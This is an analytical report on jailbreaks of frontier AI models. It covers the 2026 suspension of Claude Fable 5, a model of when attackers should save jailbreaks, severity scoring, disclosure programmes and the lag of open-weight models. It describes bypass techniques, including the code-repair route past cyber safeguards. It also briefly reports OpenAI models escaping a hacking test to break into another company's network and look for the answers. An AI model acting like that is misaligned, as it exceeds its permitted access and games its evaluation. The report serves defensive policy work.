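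A state might also gain access to a model by breaking into the company that made it. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* summarised a Financial Times article about reviews of the two companies' security. The reviews rated both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale. Someone who stole a model's parameters could use it as freely as an open-weight model, so better defences against jailbreaks make this theft more attractive.

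Some attacks may also have gone unseen. Anthropic can monitor only its own models, and Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open models for that reason. Attackers can also hide on Claude. One hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month, which mixed the attack with the real owners' traffic. The virology platform used a service that stored no data. Fable should be easier to monitor than older models because Anthropic keeps most of its traffic for at least 30 days.

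The lack of reported cases is decent evidence that states weren't misusing Fable widely by August 2026, but poor evidence that no state had jailbroken it. Suppose Anthropic had only a 20% chance of noticing each state group that jailbroke Fable, independently of the others. The chance of noticing none would be about 11% if ten groups had done it, and 80% if only one had.

### Saving a jailbreak for later

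Attackers may also be holding back jailbreaks that work. The July 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a simple mathematical model of the choice to use a jailbreak now or wait. Using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to discover and block it. Waiting is also risky, because someone else may find the jailbreak first or it may not work on the next model. But if it still works, the attacker can use it on a more capable model and gain more.

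Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months in which it has a 50% chance of being found or blocked. The chance that it still works after a delay of Δ months is then 2^(−Δ/h). Let τ be the number of months in which models double in capability. The essay assumes that each doubling adds one unit of value, so a jailbreak worth 1 today is worth 2 after one doubling and 3 after two. After Δ months it is worth 1 + Δ/τ if it still works. The expected value of waiting is the product:

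U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, the rate at which the research organisation METR finds that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. The best delay then depends on the half-life:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works | Expected value, compared with 1 for using it now |
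|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.4 |

An attacker should use a jailbreak at once if its half-life is below about three months, but might wait more than a year if the half-life is twelve months. The essay concludes that current safeguards may look stronger than they are because the best attacks haven't appeared yet.

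Nobody has measured how long secret jailbreaks typically keep working. The essay cites an estimate that unknown software flaws last for a median of about five years, but jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long. A software company may leave old code unchanged for years, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and each release could have broken old attacks.

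This also makes the smooth curve for survival unrealistic. A jailbreak is most likely to fail when the developer releases a new model, which is what the attacker is waiting for. If a new model doubles the value of a jailbreak, waiting is worthwhile only if the jailbreak has a better than even chance of still working. In 0DIN's tests, the number of known jailbreaks that worked fell by 30% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and by 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. An attacker would do well to wait for a release like the first, but would lose most of the jailbreak's value by waiting for one like the second. Secret jailbreaks should survive better than published ones, but an attacker can't know in advance which kind of release is coming.

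How long the attacker should wait also depends on how the jailbreak's value grows. If value doubles whenever capability does, instead of rising by one unit, the expected value is 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h), which has no peak. The attacker should then wait indefinitely if the half-life is longer than 4.3 months, and use the jailbreak immediately if it is shorter. The essay notes that value might grow faster than it assumes, or level off, which would favour using the jailbreak sooner.

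Spies often can't wait, either. The Russian group wanted drone technology during a war, and the plans for this year's drone will be worth less next year. If a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months and the value of the stolen information also halves every 12 months, the jailbreak's effective half-life is six months, and the best delay falls from 13 months to about four.

The essay also treats the decision mainly as whether to use a jailbreak now or later. But an agency with several jailbreaks could use the easily found ones now and save the best, or use its best one rarely, on important targets. This makes stockpiling against well-defended models more plausible than the formula suggests. Stockpiling makes little sense for a model such as Grok 4.5, because new jailbreaks for it are so easy to find.

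The known cases don't settle whether anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. GTG-1002 sent several requests a second and made little effort to protect its method, but that method was a pretext anyone could think of, so it wasn't worth saving. Attackers who were saving a better jailbreak wouldn't appear in a threat report. If such attackers exist, there should be a burst of successful attacks some months after a much more capable model comes out. Anthropic had reported no such burst with Fable by the end of August 2026, but it was too soon for that to be much evidence against stockpiling.

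Testers could get better evidence by measuring the half-life themselves. UK AISI or a private firm could withhold some of its jailbreaks from the developer, try them on each new release and record how many still worked. But those weaknesses would stay unfixed in the meantime, and an attacker might find them too.

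## Should one jailbreak be enough to withdraw a model?

One jailbreak should be enough to withdraw a model if it gives attackers a dangerous ability they couldn't easily get elsewhere and the developer can't block it quickly while the model stays in use. Most jailbreaks fall far short of that and, on the public evidence, so did the one that led to Claude Fable 5 being taken offline in June 2026. But US officials had to judge it within days, with no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one.

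### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service also offers Claude models, soon found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the finding reached the Trump administration, partly through Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy's phone call with the White House. It wasn't clear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. According to CNAS, the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

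At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, so the directive also covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models available. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm. CNAS describes the directive as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

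On 26 June, the government let some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about what it would refuse. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

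### What the Amazon researchers found

The first detailed public account of Amazon's report came from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic had shown Moussouris the report and asked for an opinion. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

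A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs as a list of weaknesses in software that other people are still running. A script that tests a repair is also dual use, because it tries to trigger the flaw and may succeed on any unrepaired copy. This may be why Anthropic describes one output as code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, while Moussouris describes scripts for testing patches.

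The finding was both a jailbreak and ordinary defensive work. Moussouris denies that it was a "guardrail bypass" and told The Atlantic that the model was working as intended. That goes a little too far, because Fable 5 had refused the direct request, and Anthropic accepts that the researchers reached something its classifiers were set to block. But the behaviour lay in the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution.

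Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the report can easily repeat the comparison. Moussouris and many other security professionals also said that other models could do this kind of work.

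The comparison covers only what the researchers got out of Fable 5. Known and planted flaws make good tests because the answers can be checked, but success on them doesn't show whether the same approach would find difficult, unknown flaws, which is what makes a Mythos-class model dangerous. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it did. Kahn points out that the technique did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them into an attack on its own. The jailbreak was also far from agentic, since people had to carry the work from one step to the next.

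### The new classifier

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% figure probably overstates what the fix achieves. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, so a user may still get the answer from the weaker model. The classifier mainly protects against someone extending the technique to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The figure also covers only one known technique, not new ones that attackers may try.

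Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the specific technique, so the first claim was too strong, but the extra false alarms support the claim about defenders. In a 2 July post, "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders", Moussouris argued that the suspension had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down.

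According to Anthropic, the researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) who praised Fable 5's safeguards had tested both the old and new versions. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. If Anthropic reports the researchers' view correctly, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the department restricted it.

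### The case for acting

The public knows little about the government's evidence. The directive gave no details of the national security concern, and Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS mentions reports from several companies besides Amazon, so officials may have seen more than the public has.

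The government had a reasonable argument for caution even without secret evidence. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since Fable 5 is the same model underneath, only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. When researchers get past some of those safeguards within days of launch, nobody can be sure at first how many more the method will get past.

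Suppose that keeping a model offline costs its users C per day, and that a serious jailbreak would cause extra harm of H per day if the model stayed online. If q is the probability that the jailbreak is serious, suspending the model is worthwhile when

q × H > C.

If H is 100 times C, a probability of just over 1% is enough. But H should include only harm that attackers couldn't do equally well with another model, and q should change as test results come in. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had found that other public models could discover the same flaws, and an independent tester could have checked this within a few days. The argument therefore supports a pause of a few days much better than a suspension of more than two weeks.

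The government could also have asked Anthropic for a less drastic measure, such as blocking almost all cybersecurity requests while the company investigated, as it had done with biology requests at launch. Blocking every request to repair code would have annoyed programmers less than losing the whole model, and it wouldn't have affected people using Fable 5 for unrelated tasks such as translation.

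Export controls were poorly suited to the problem because they depend on the user's nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital lost access to the model.

Personal hostility may also have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer might have contributed to the controls. Chris Krebs, whom Trump had fired as head of the US cybersecurity agency, had also vouched for Moussouris's analysis. Willison quotes another passage of the Axios report, in which a source suggested that the dispute might end once "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Anonymous remarks are weak evidence of why a government acted, but they would matter less if a technical assessment had been published.

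### Would the same standard stop every launch?

Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Taken literally, that is probably right, because by the end of 2025 UK AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 after UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, a much worse result than Amazon's.

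Because the standard was applied only to Fable 5, users who lost access were told in an error message to use Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and had stopped fewer known jailbreaks in 0DIN's tests.

The government might reply that a narrow jailbreak disqualifies only models with exceptional hacking abilities, which would exempt Opus 4.8 and most others. That standard is easier to defend, but it would still apply to each company's strongest model as abilities improve. It would also give developers a reason to say less about what their models can do.

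Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block a launch. It complained that the directive didn't come from a transparent, fair and clear legal process based on technical facts. When it later announced Fable 5's return, the company promised designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing.

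### The security professionals

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the startup Corridor and formerly at Facebook, organised it. The signatories included people from Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google. They argued that defenders were already using other models, including open ones, to look for flaws, and that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. They also noted that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that people in the field had joked about them on launch day.

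Most of the signatories probably hadn't read Amazon's report. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that colleagues had staked their reputations on the belief that the controls were a mistake whatever the report contained. The letter is therefore good evidence of what defenders thought of the policy, but it isn't independent evidence about the jailbreak.

The signatories' two main arguments are also in tension. They said that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but also that the government was taking the best capabilities away from defenders. If other models are nearly as good, defenders lost little from the suspension, but if Fable 5 is much better, a serious jailbreak of it would matter more. Both arguments can hold if Fable 5 is better overall but the technique in Amazon's report produced only results that other models could also produce, as Anthropic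 found.

Moussouris's most specific argument draws on earlier export controls. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. Moussouris was on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work. The precedent shows how easily a rule aimed at attackers can hinder defenders, and how long correcting the rule can take, though it doesn't show that Fable 5 was safe.

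### A process for the next incident

CNAS thinks the US government should expect more jailbreaks and decide in advance how to handle them. Its June 2026 briefing recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet model developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a standing process to reproduce newly reported jailbreaks, try variations of them, test them on other companies' models and assess their severity before the government chose a response.

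In the Fable 5 case, testing the jailbreak on other companies' models would have addressed the main factual dispute. If CAISI had run Anthropic's comparison and got the same result, Anthropic wouldn't have had to vouch for its own product. Testing variations of the jailbreak would have been just as useful, because Anthropic's published comparison didn't address whether a small change might unlock something worse.

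CNAS also lists responses short of a shutdown. The developer can fix the specific jailbreak, correct a wider weakness in its safeguards, or limit access to people with verified identities. It would cut off public access only in the most serious cases. Meanwhile, the government can help likely targets improve their security, which would be useful even if the attackers switched to another model.

A central process might also help the people who report jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, says that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to fix it and don't guarantee that they will act. A tester who thinks a developer is being complacent can turn only to the press or the government, and most testers can't reach the White House by phone as Amazon could.

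### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic said after the suspension that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July 2026 as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

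The level depends on four scores. CNAS independently proposed four axes of its own, and three of them correspond roughly to Anthropic's:

| Anthropic's axis | Low score | High score | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts | Unlocks |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack | Universality |
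| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | None |
| Discoverability | Specialists need months to find it, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is already public | Diffusion |

The fourth CNAS axis is depth, or how long a jailbreak lasts, which Anthropic doesn't score separately.

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could help expert hackers a lot and still work so inconsistently that only a specialist in prompting could use it. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell good results from bad ones. The Chinese espionage group that used Claude in 2025 had this problem when the model reported passwords that didn't work.

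A scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level, but a capability gain of zero makes the jailbreak CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A simple example of SQL injection, a long-known way of sending unauthorised commands to a website's database, rates CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

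A scorer may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something very dangerous, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix the weakness soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed jailbreak. The rule stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing level and then arguing it down, but not from scoring the axes too low in the first place.

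Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak that found Log4Shell would have been severe in December 2021 but rates CJS-0 now. A severity level needs a date because a jailbreak that rates high at a model's launch may rate zero a year later, even if no one has fixed it.

This is a sensible way to measure what a particular jailbreak adds. But if a careless company released a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models would become less severe on the scale, even though the world would have become more dangerous.

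### Two invented jailbreaks

The scores and arithmetic below are illustrative. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and a total of 1–4 points means low, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–16 critical.

In the one-off case, a user tries dozens of wordings before a model explains how to exploit one flaw in an office printer. Weaker models can explain most of it, and the wording doesn't work for any other flaw. In the agentic case, professional testers spend months developing a technique that keeps an agent working through a whole break-in, from finding a way into the network to copying the files. The technique works on most of the test networks they try, and they report it only to the developer.

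| Axis | One-off jailbreak | Agentic jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |
| Illustrative level | CJS-1 (low) | CJS-3 (high) |

If one of the testers posted the agentic technique online, its discoverability score would rise to 4 and its total to 14, which is rated critical. The developer would then have to act much faster, even though the model hadn't changed.

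The length of the task affects these scores only indirectly. A technique that keeps working through a whole break-in saves an expert more time than one that yields a single answer, and it leaves the attacker with less to do, so it tends to score higher on capability gain and ease of weaponization. But if the agentic technique worked on only one vulnerability, its breadth score would fall to 0 and its total to 7, which is rated medium. That would be too low if the vulnerability were in a mail server used by half the world's companies. A careful scorer would raise the level, but a separate score for depth would make the result depend less on the scorer's judgment.

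Under these illustrative bands, a one-point disagreement about capability gain could move the Amazon jailbreak three CJS levels. If weaker models can do everything it revealed, its capability gain is 0 and it is CJS-0. A sceptical official might instead think Fable 5 did the work slightly better and give it a 1. The technique worked on more than one flaw (2 for breadth), took some manual work (2 for ease) and was in the headlines within three days (4 for discoverability), so the total would be 9 points, or CJS-3.

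### Criticisms and current status

Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes a common language for jailbreaks but warns against repeating the mistakes security teams made with CVSS. For years, US government agencies used CVSS scores to decide how soon to fix each flaw, though the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected computer. The essay cites research showing that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision method that considers more of the circumstances.

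Resilient Cyber expects the same trouble with jailbreaks because Anthropic's axes leave out what the model is connected to. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. One reply is that the developer can't know every customer's setup, so it should publish a general score for each customer to adjust. But the essay notes that most organisations using CVSS didn't make the adjustments they were supposed to. The general score is still the relevant one for deciding whether to withdraw a model from everyone, and the developer should probably set it on the assumption that some customers will give the model powerful tools.

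The essay also objects that companies would be grading jailbreaks of their own models. The floor rule only partly addresses this because, as the Amazon example shows, a company can end the process by scoring the capability gain as zero. Having competitors in the drafting group helps a little more. Amazon, whose researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, is one of them. But all of these companies share an interest in keeping governments from withdrawing models.

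Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to run the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a scoring system that covers jailbreaks and other weaknesses of AI systems. The essay's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in recommending OWASP, but the project's members also include people from the National Security Agency, MITRE and Anthropic itself. The essay describes competing scales as the worst outcome, because one company might then rate a jailbreak "high" and another "medium".

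The companies have moved towards a common scale. In November 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks, based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. The forum is an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, so companies would still be setting the standard for judging their own models.

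## If jailbreaks cannot be ruled out, what do safeguards still achieve?

Safeguards that experts can beat still stop most non-experts. They also slow the experts down, give the developer evidence that helps catch them, and give defenders time to fix software before attackers get the same abilities. How much each effect helps depends on the attacker.

### Which attackers do safeguards affect?

Making jailbreaks harder and more expensive to find mainly stops attackers with little money, skill or patience. Criminal groups can pay for a jailbreak, but they need to earn the money back. Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and each break-in earns $1,000. A group that uses it for ten break-ins before the developer fixes the weakness loses $4,000, while a group that manages a hundred makes $86,000. Money is no obstacle for a state, and some groups with modest funds are learning the skills. Gleave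 and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack plans.

Delay affects skilled attackers too, including states, but it only helps if something changes in the meantime. For example, the developer may fix the weakness, or the attacker's information may go out of date.

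Developers can detect misuse by anyone who sends requests to their servers. Detection caught the Chinese espionage group in 2025, though only after several break-ins. Failed attempts also leave evidence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an attacker who tries one model after another until they find a weak one, give up, or attract the attention of security staff. Detection does little against someone who needs only one answer and has already received it.

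Fixing software flaws protects against all attackers, whichever AI model they use. Once a company has installed a fix, even a spy agency with its own AI can't use that flaw against it.

### Finding and fixing

How quickly a developer fixes jailbreaks can matter as much as how hard they are to find. Suppose a skilled team needs ten days to find each new jailbreak. If the developer blocks each one after a day, the team has a working jailbreak about 9% of the time (one day in 11). If the developer takes two weeks, the figure is 58% (14 days in 24). A team that keeps spare jailbreaks would have a working one more of the time.

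After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity.

A response team depends on people reporting what they find. In August 2026, Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they can't see the criteria for grading their reports. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them.

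Some secrecy is sensible, because criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. But these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay for reports, but it lets anyone submit one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

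Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, but these don't let users describe a jailbreak technique. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. That is one person's experience, but nine months later Grok was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests.

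Companies have reasons to avoid such reports, because a written record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them, and admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Gleave and Barton-Cooper therefore want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies together, and let researchers publish after a limited period. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI into the center's process. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so it has a stake in the system, but outsiders can check most of the gaps in the companies' published rules.

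Jailbreaks tend to be harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. Programmers can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and test the result. A jailbreak exploits the way a model or classifier generalises from its training examples, so training it to block one wording may not block a similar one.

FAR.AI's toolkit recombines known components into attacks, so disabling one component can stop many attacks at once. Suppose there are 20 components and each attack combines three of them, which gives 1,140 possible attacks. Blocking one attack leaves 1,139, while making one component useless removes 171, or 15%. Developers can sometimes make this broader kind of repair. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and systematic variations on older attacks failed against GPT-6 Astra. A new kind of attack would still need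 its own repair.

### Attackers can use another model

Even a perfect repair protects only one company's model. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security writer, made this objection in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, published on the blog Schneier on Security in August 2026. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters for the test, so the incident is not evidence that those filters fail.

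Schneier argued that the ability to do such things can't be contained. Smaller open models can match frontier ones with a better harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Moonshot had also just released Kimi K3, an open model that Schneier considered a rival to the best American ones. Schneier concluded that limiting access, blocking queries and controlling exports are futile, and that governments should concentrate on defence. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes a similar view.

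Schneier overrated Kimi K3, at least for hacking. The US standards agency NIST found that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, in 41 attempts on ExploitBench. The most capable models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average. NIST's AI center, CAISI, had also judged GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

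But the next open models were much better. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64–100% of the time.

### How far behind are open models?

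How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the ability in question. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability by finding when a public closed model first reached each open model's score on an index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag in general ability of four months as of May 2026.

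Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated the gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model on its cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but almost seven on long simulated attacks, which are closer to what someone would use an agentic jailbreak to do. UK AISI considers the figure for long attacks weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

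UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out.

These estimates may understate the lag if open models do unusually well on familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

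### How much time can safeguards buy?

Suppose a company develops a model with a new hacking ability and gives it only to trusted defenders for r months. It then releases the model to the public with safeguards, and attackers need another J months to find a jailbreak good enough for serious use. Meanwhile, an open model with the same ability appears L months after the first one. The defenders' head start is whichever is shorter:

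T = min(r + J, L)

With a lag of six months and two months of restricted access, the results are:

| Time the safeguards hold after public release (J) | Defenders' head start (T) |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months |
| 4 months | 6 months |
| 40 months | 6 months |

Safeguards that hold for 40 months delay attackers no longer than safeguards that hold for four, because by then attackers can download an equivalent open model. Developers therefore can't keep any particular ability away from attackers for long. But each new closed model may have abilities that no open model has yet, so good safeguards on each one could keep attackers who rely on open models about six months behind.

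A lead of a few months is long enough to find and repair many software vulnerabilities. Schneier accepts that American companies may have such a lead, but he goes too far in treating it as too short to matter. Fasano and colleagues report that when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, only to selected partners in April 2026, those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

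A competitor's closed model can shorten the head start. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but UK AISI's experts got past them within hours. L should therefore be the time until attackers can use any equivalent model, open or closed. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for safeguards, based on defences some developers already use, and suggests that governments require it when they buy AI. That could improve the safeguards on the least protected closed models, but it wouldn't help with open ones.

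Defenders also have to get their repairs to users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some security fixes in its source code before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave these fixes to GLM-5.3, which worked out what each fix was for and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The victim only had to load a web page. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to exploit a flaw they couldn't have found themselves. Finding 10,000 flaws makes people safer only if the fixes reach users before attacks based on those fixes do.

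### Removing the ability itself

Jailbreaks can't extract an ability the model lacks. Removing dangerous material from the training data could therefore protect an open model, where classifiers and bans are useless, and add another safeguard to a closed one.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising with more training, partly because general programming data contained security material. It removed security-related data from two stages of training and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice.

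A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%, but an attacker would hardly notice the difference on most tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%. Other improvements in training therefore added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed. UK AISI's later comparison with Mythos 5 used the filtered model.

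Moonshot says it aimed not to extend how much open models can help with hacking, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. By that standard the filtering may have helped a little, though Moonshot ran the test itself. The result also suggests why cyber ability is hard to remove. Writing an exploit takes much the same skills as finding and fixing bugs, so removing those skills would leave a poor programming model.

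Filtering has worked better in biology, where danger depends more on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, whereas refusal training on an open model is often easy to undo.

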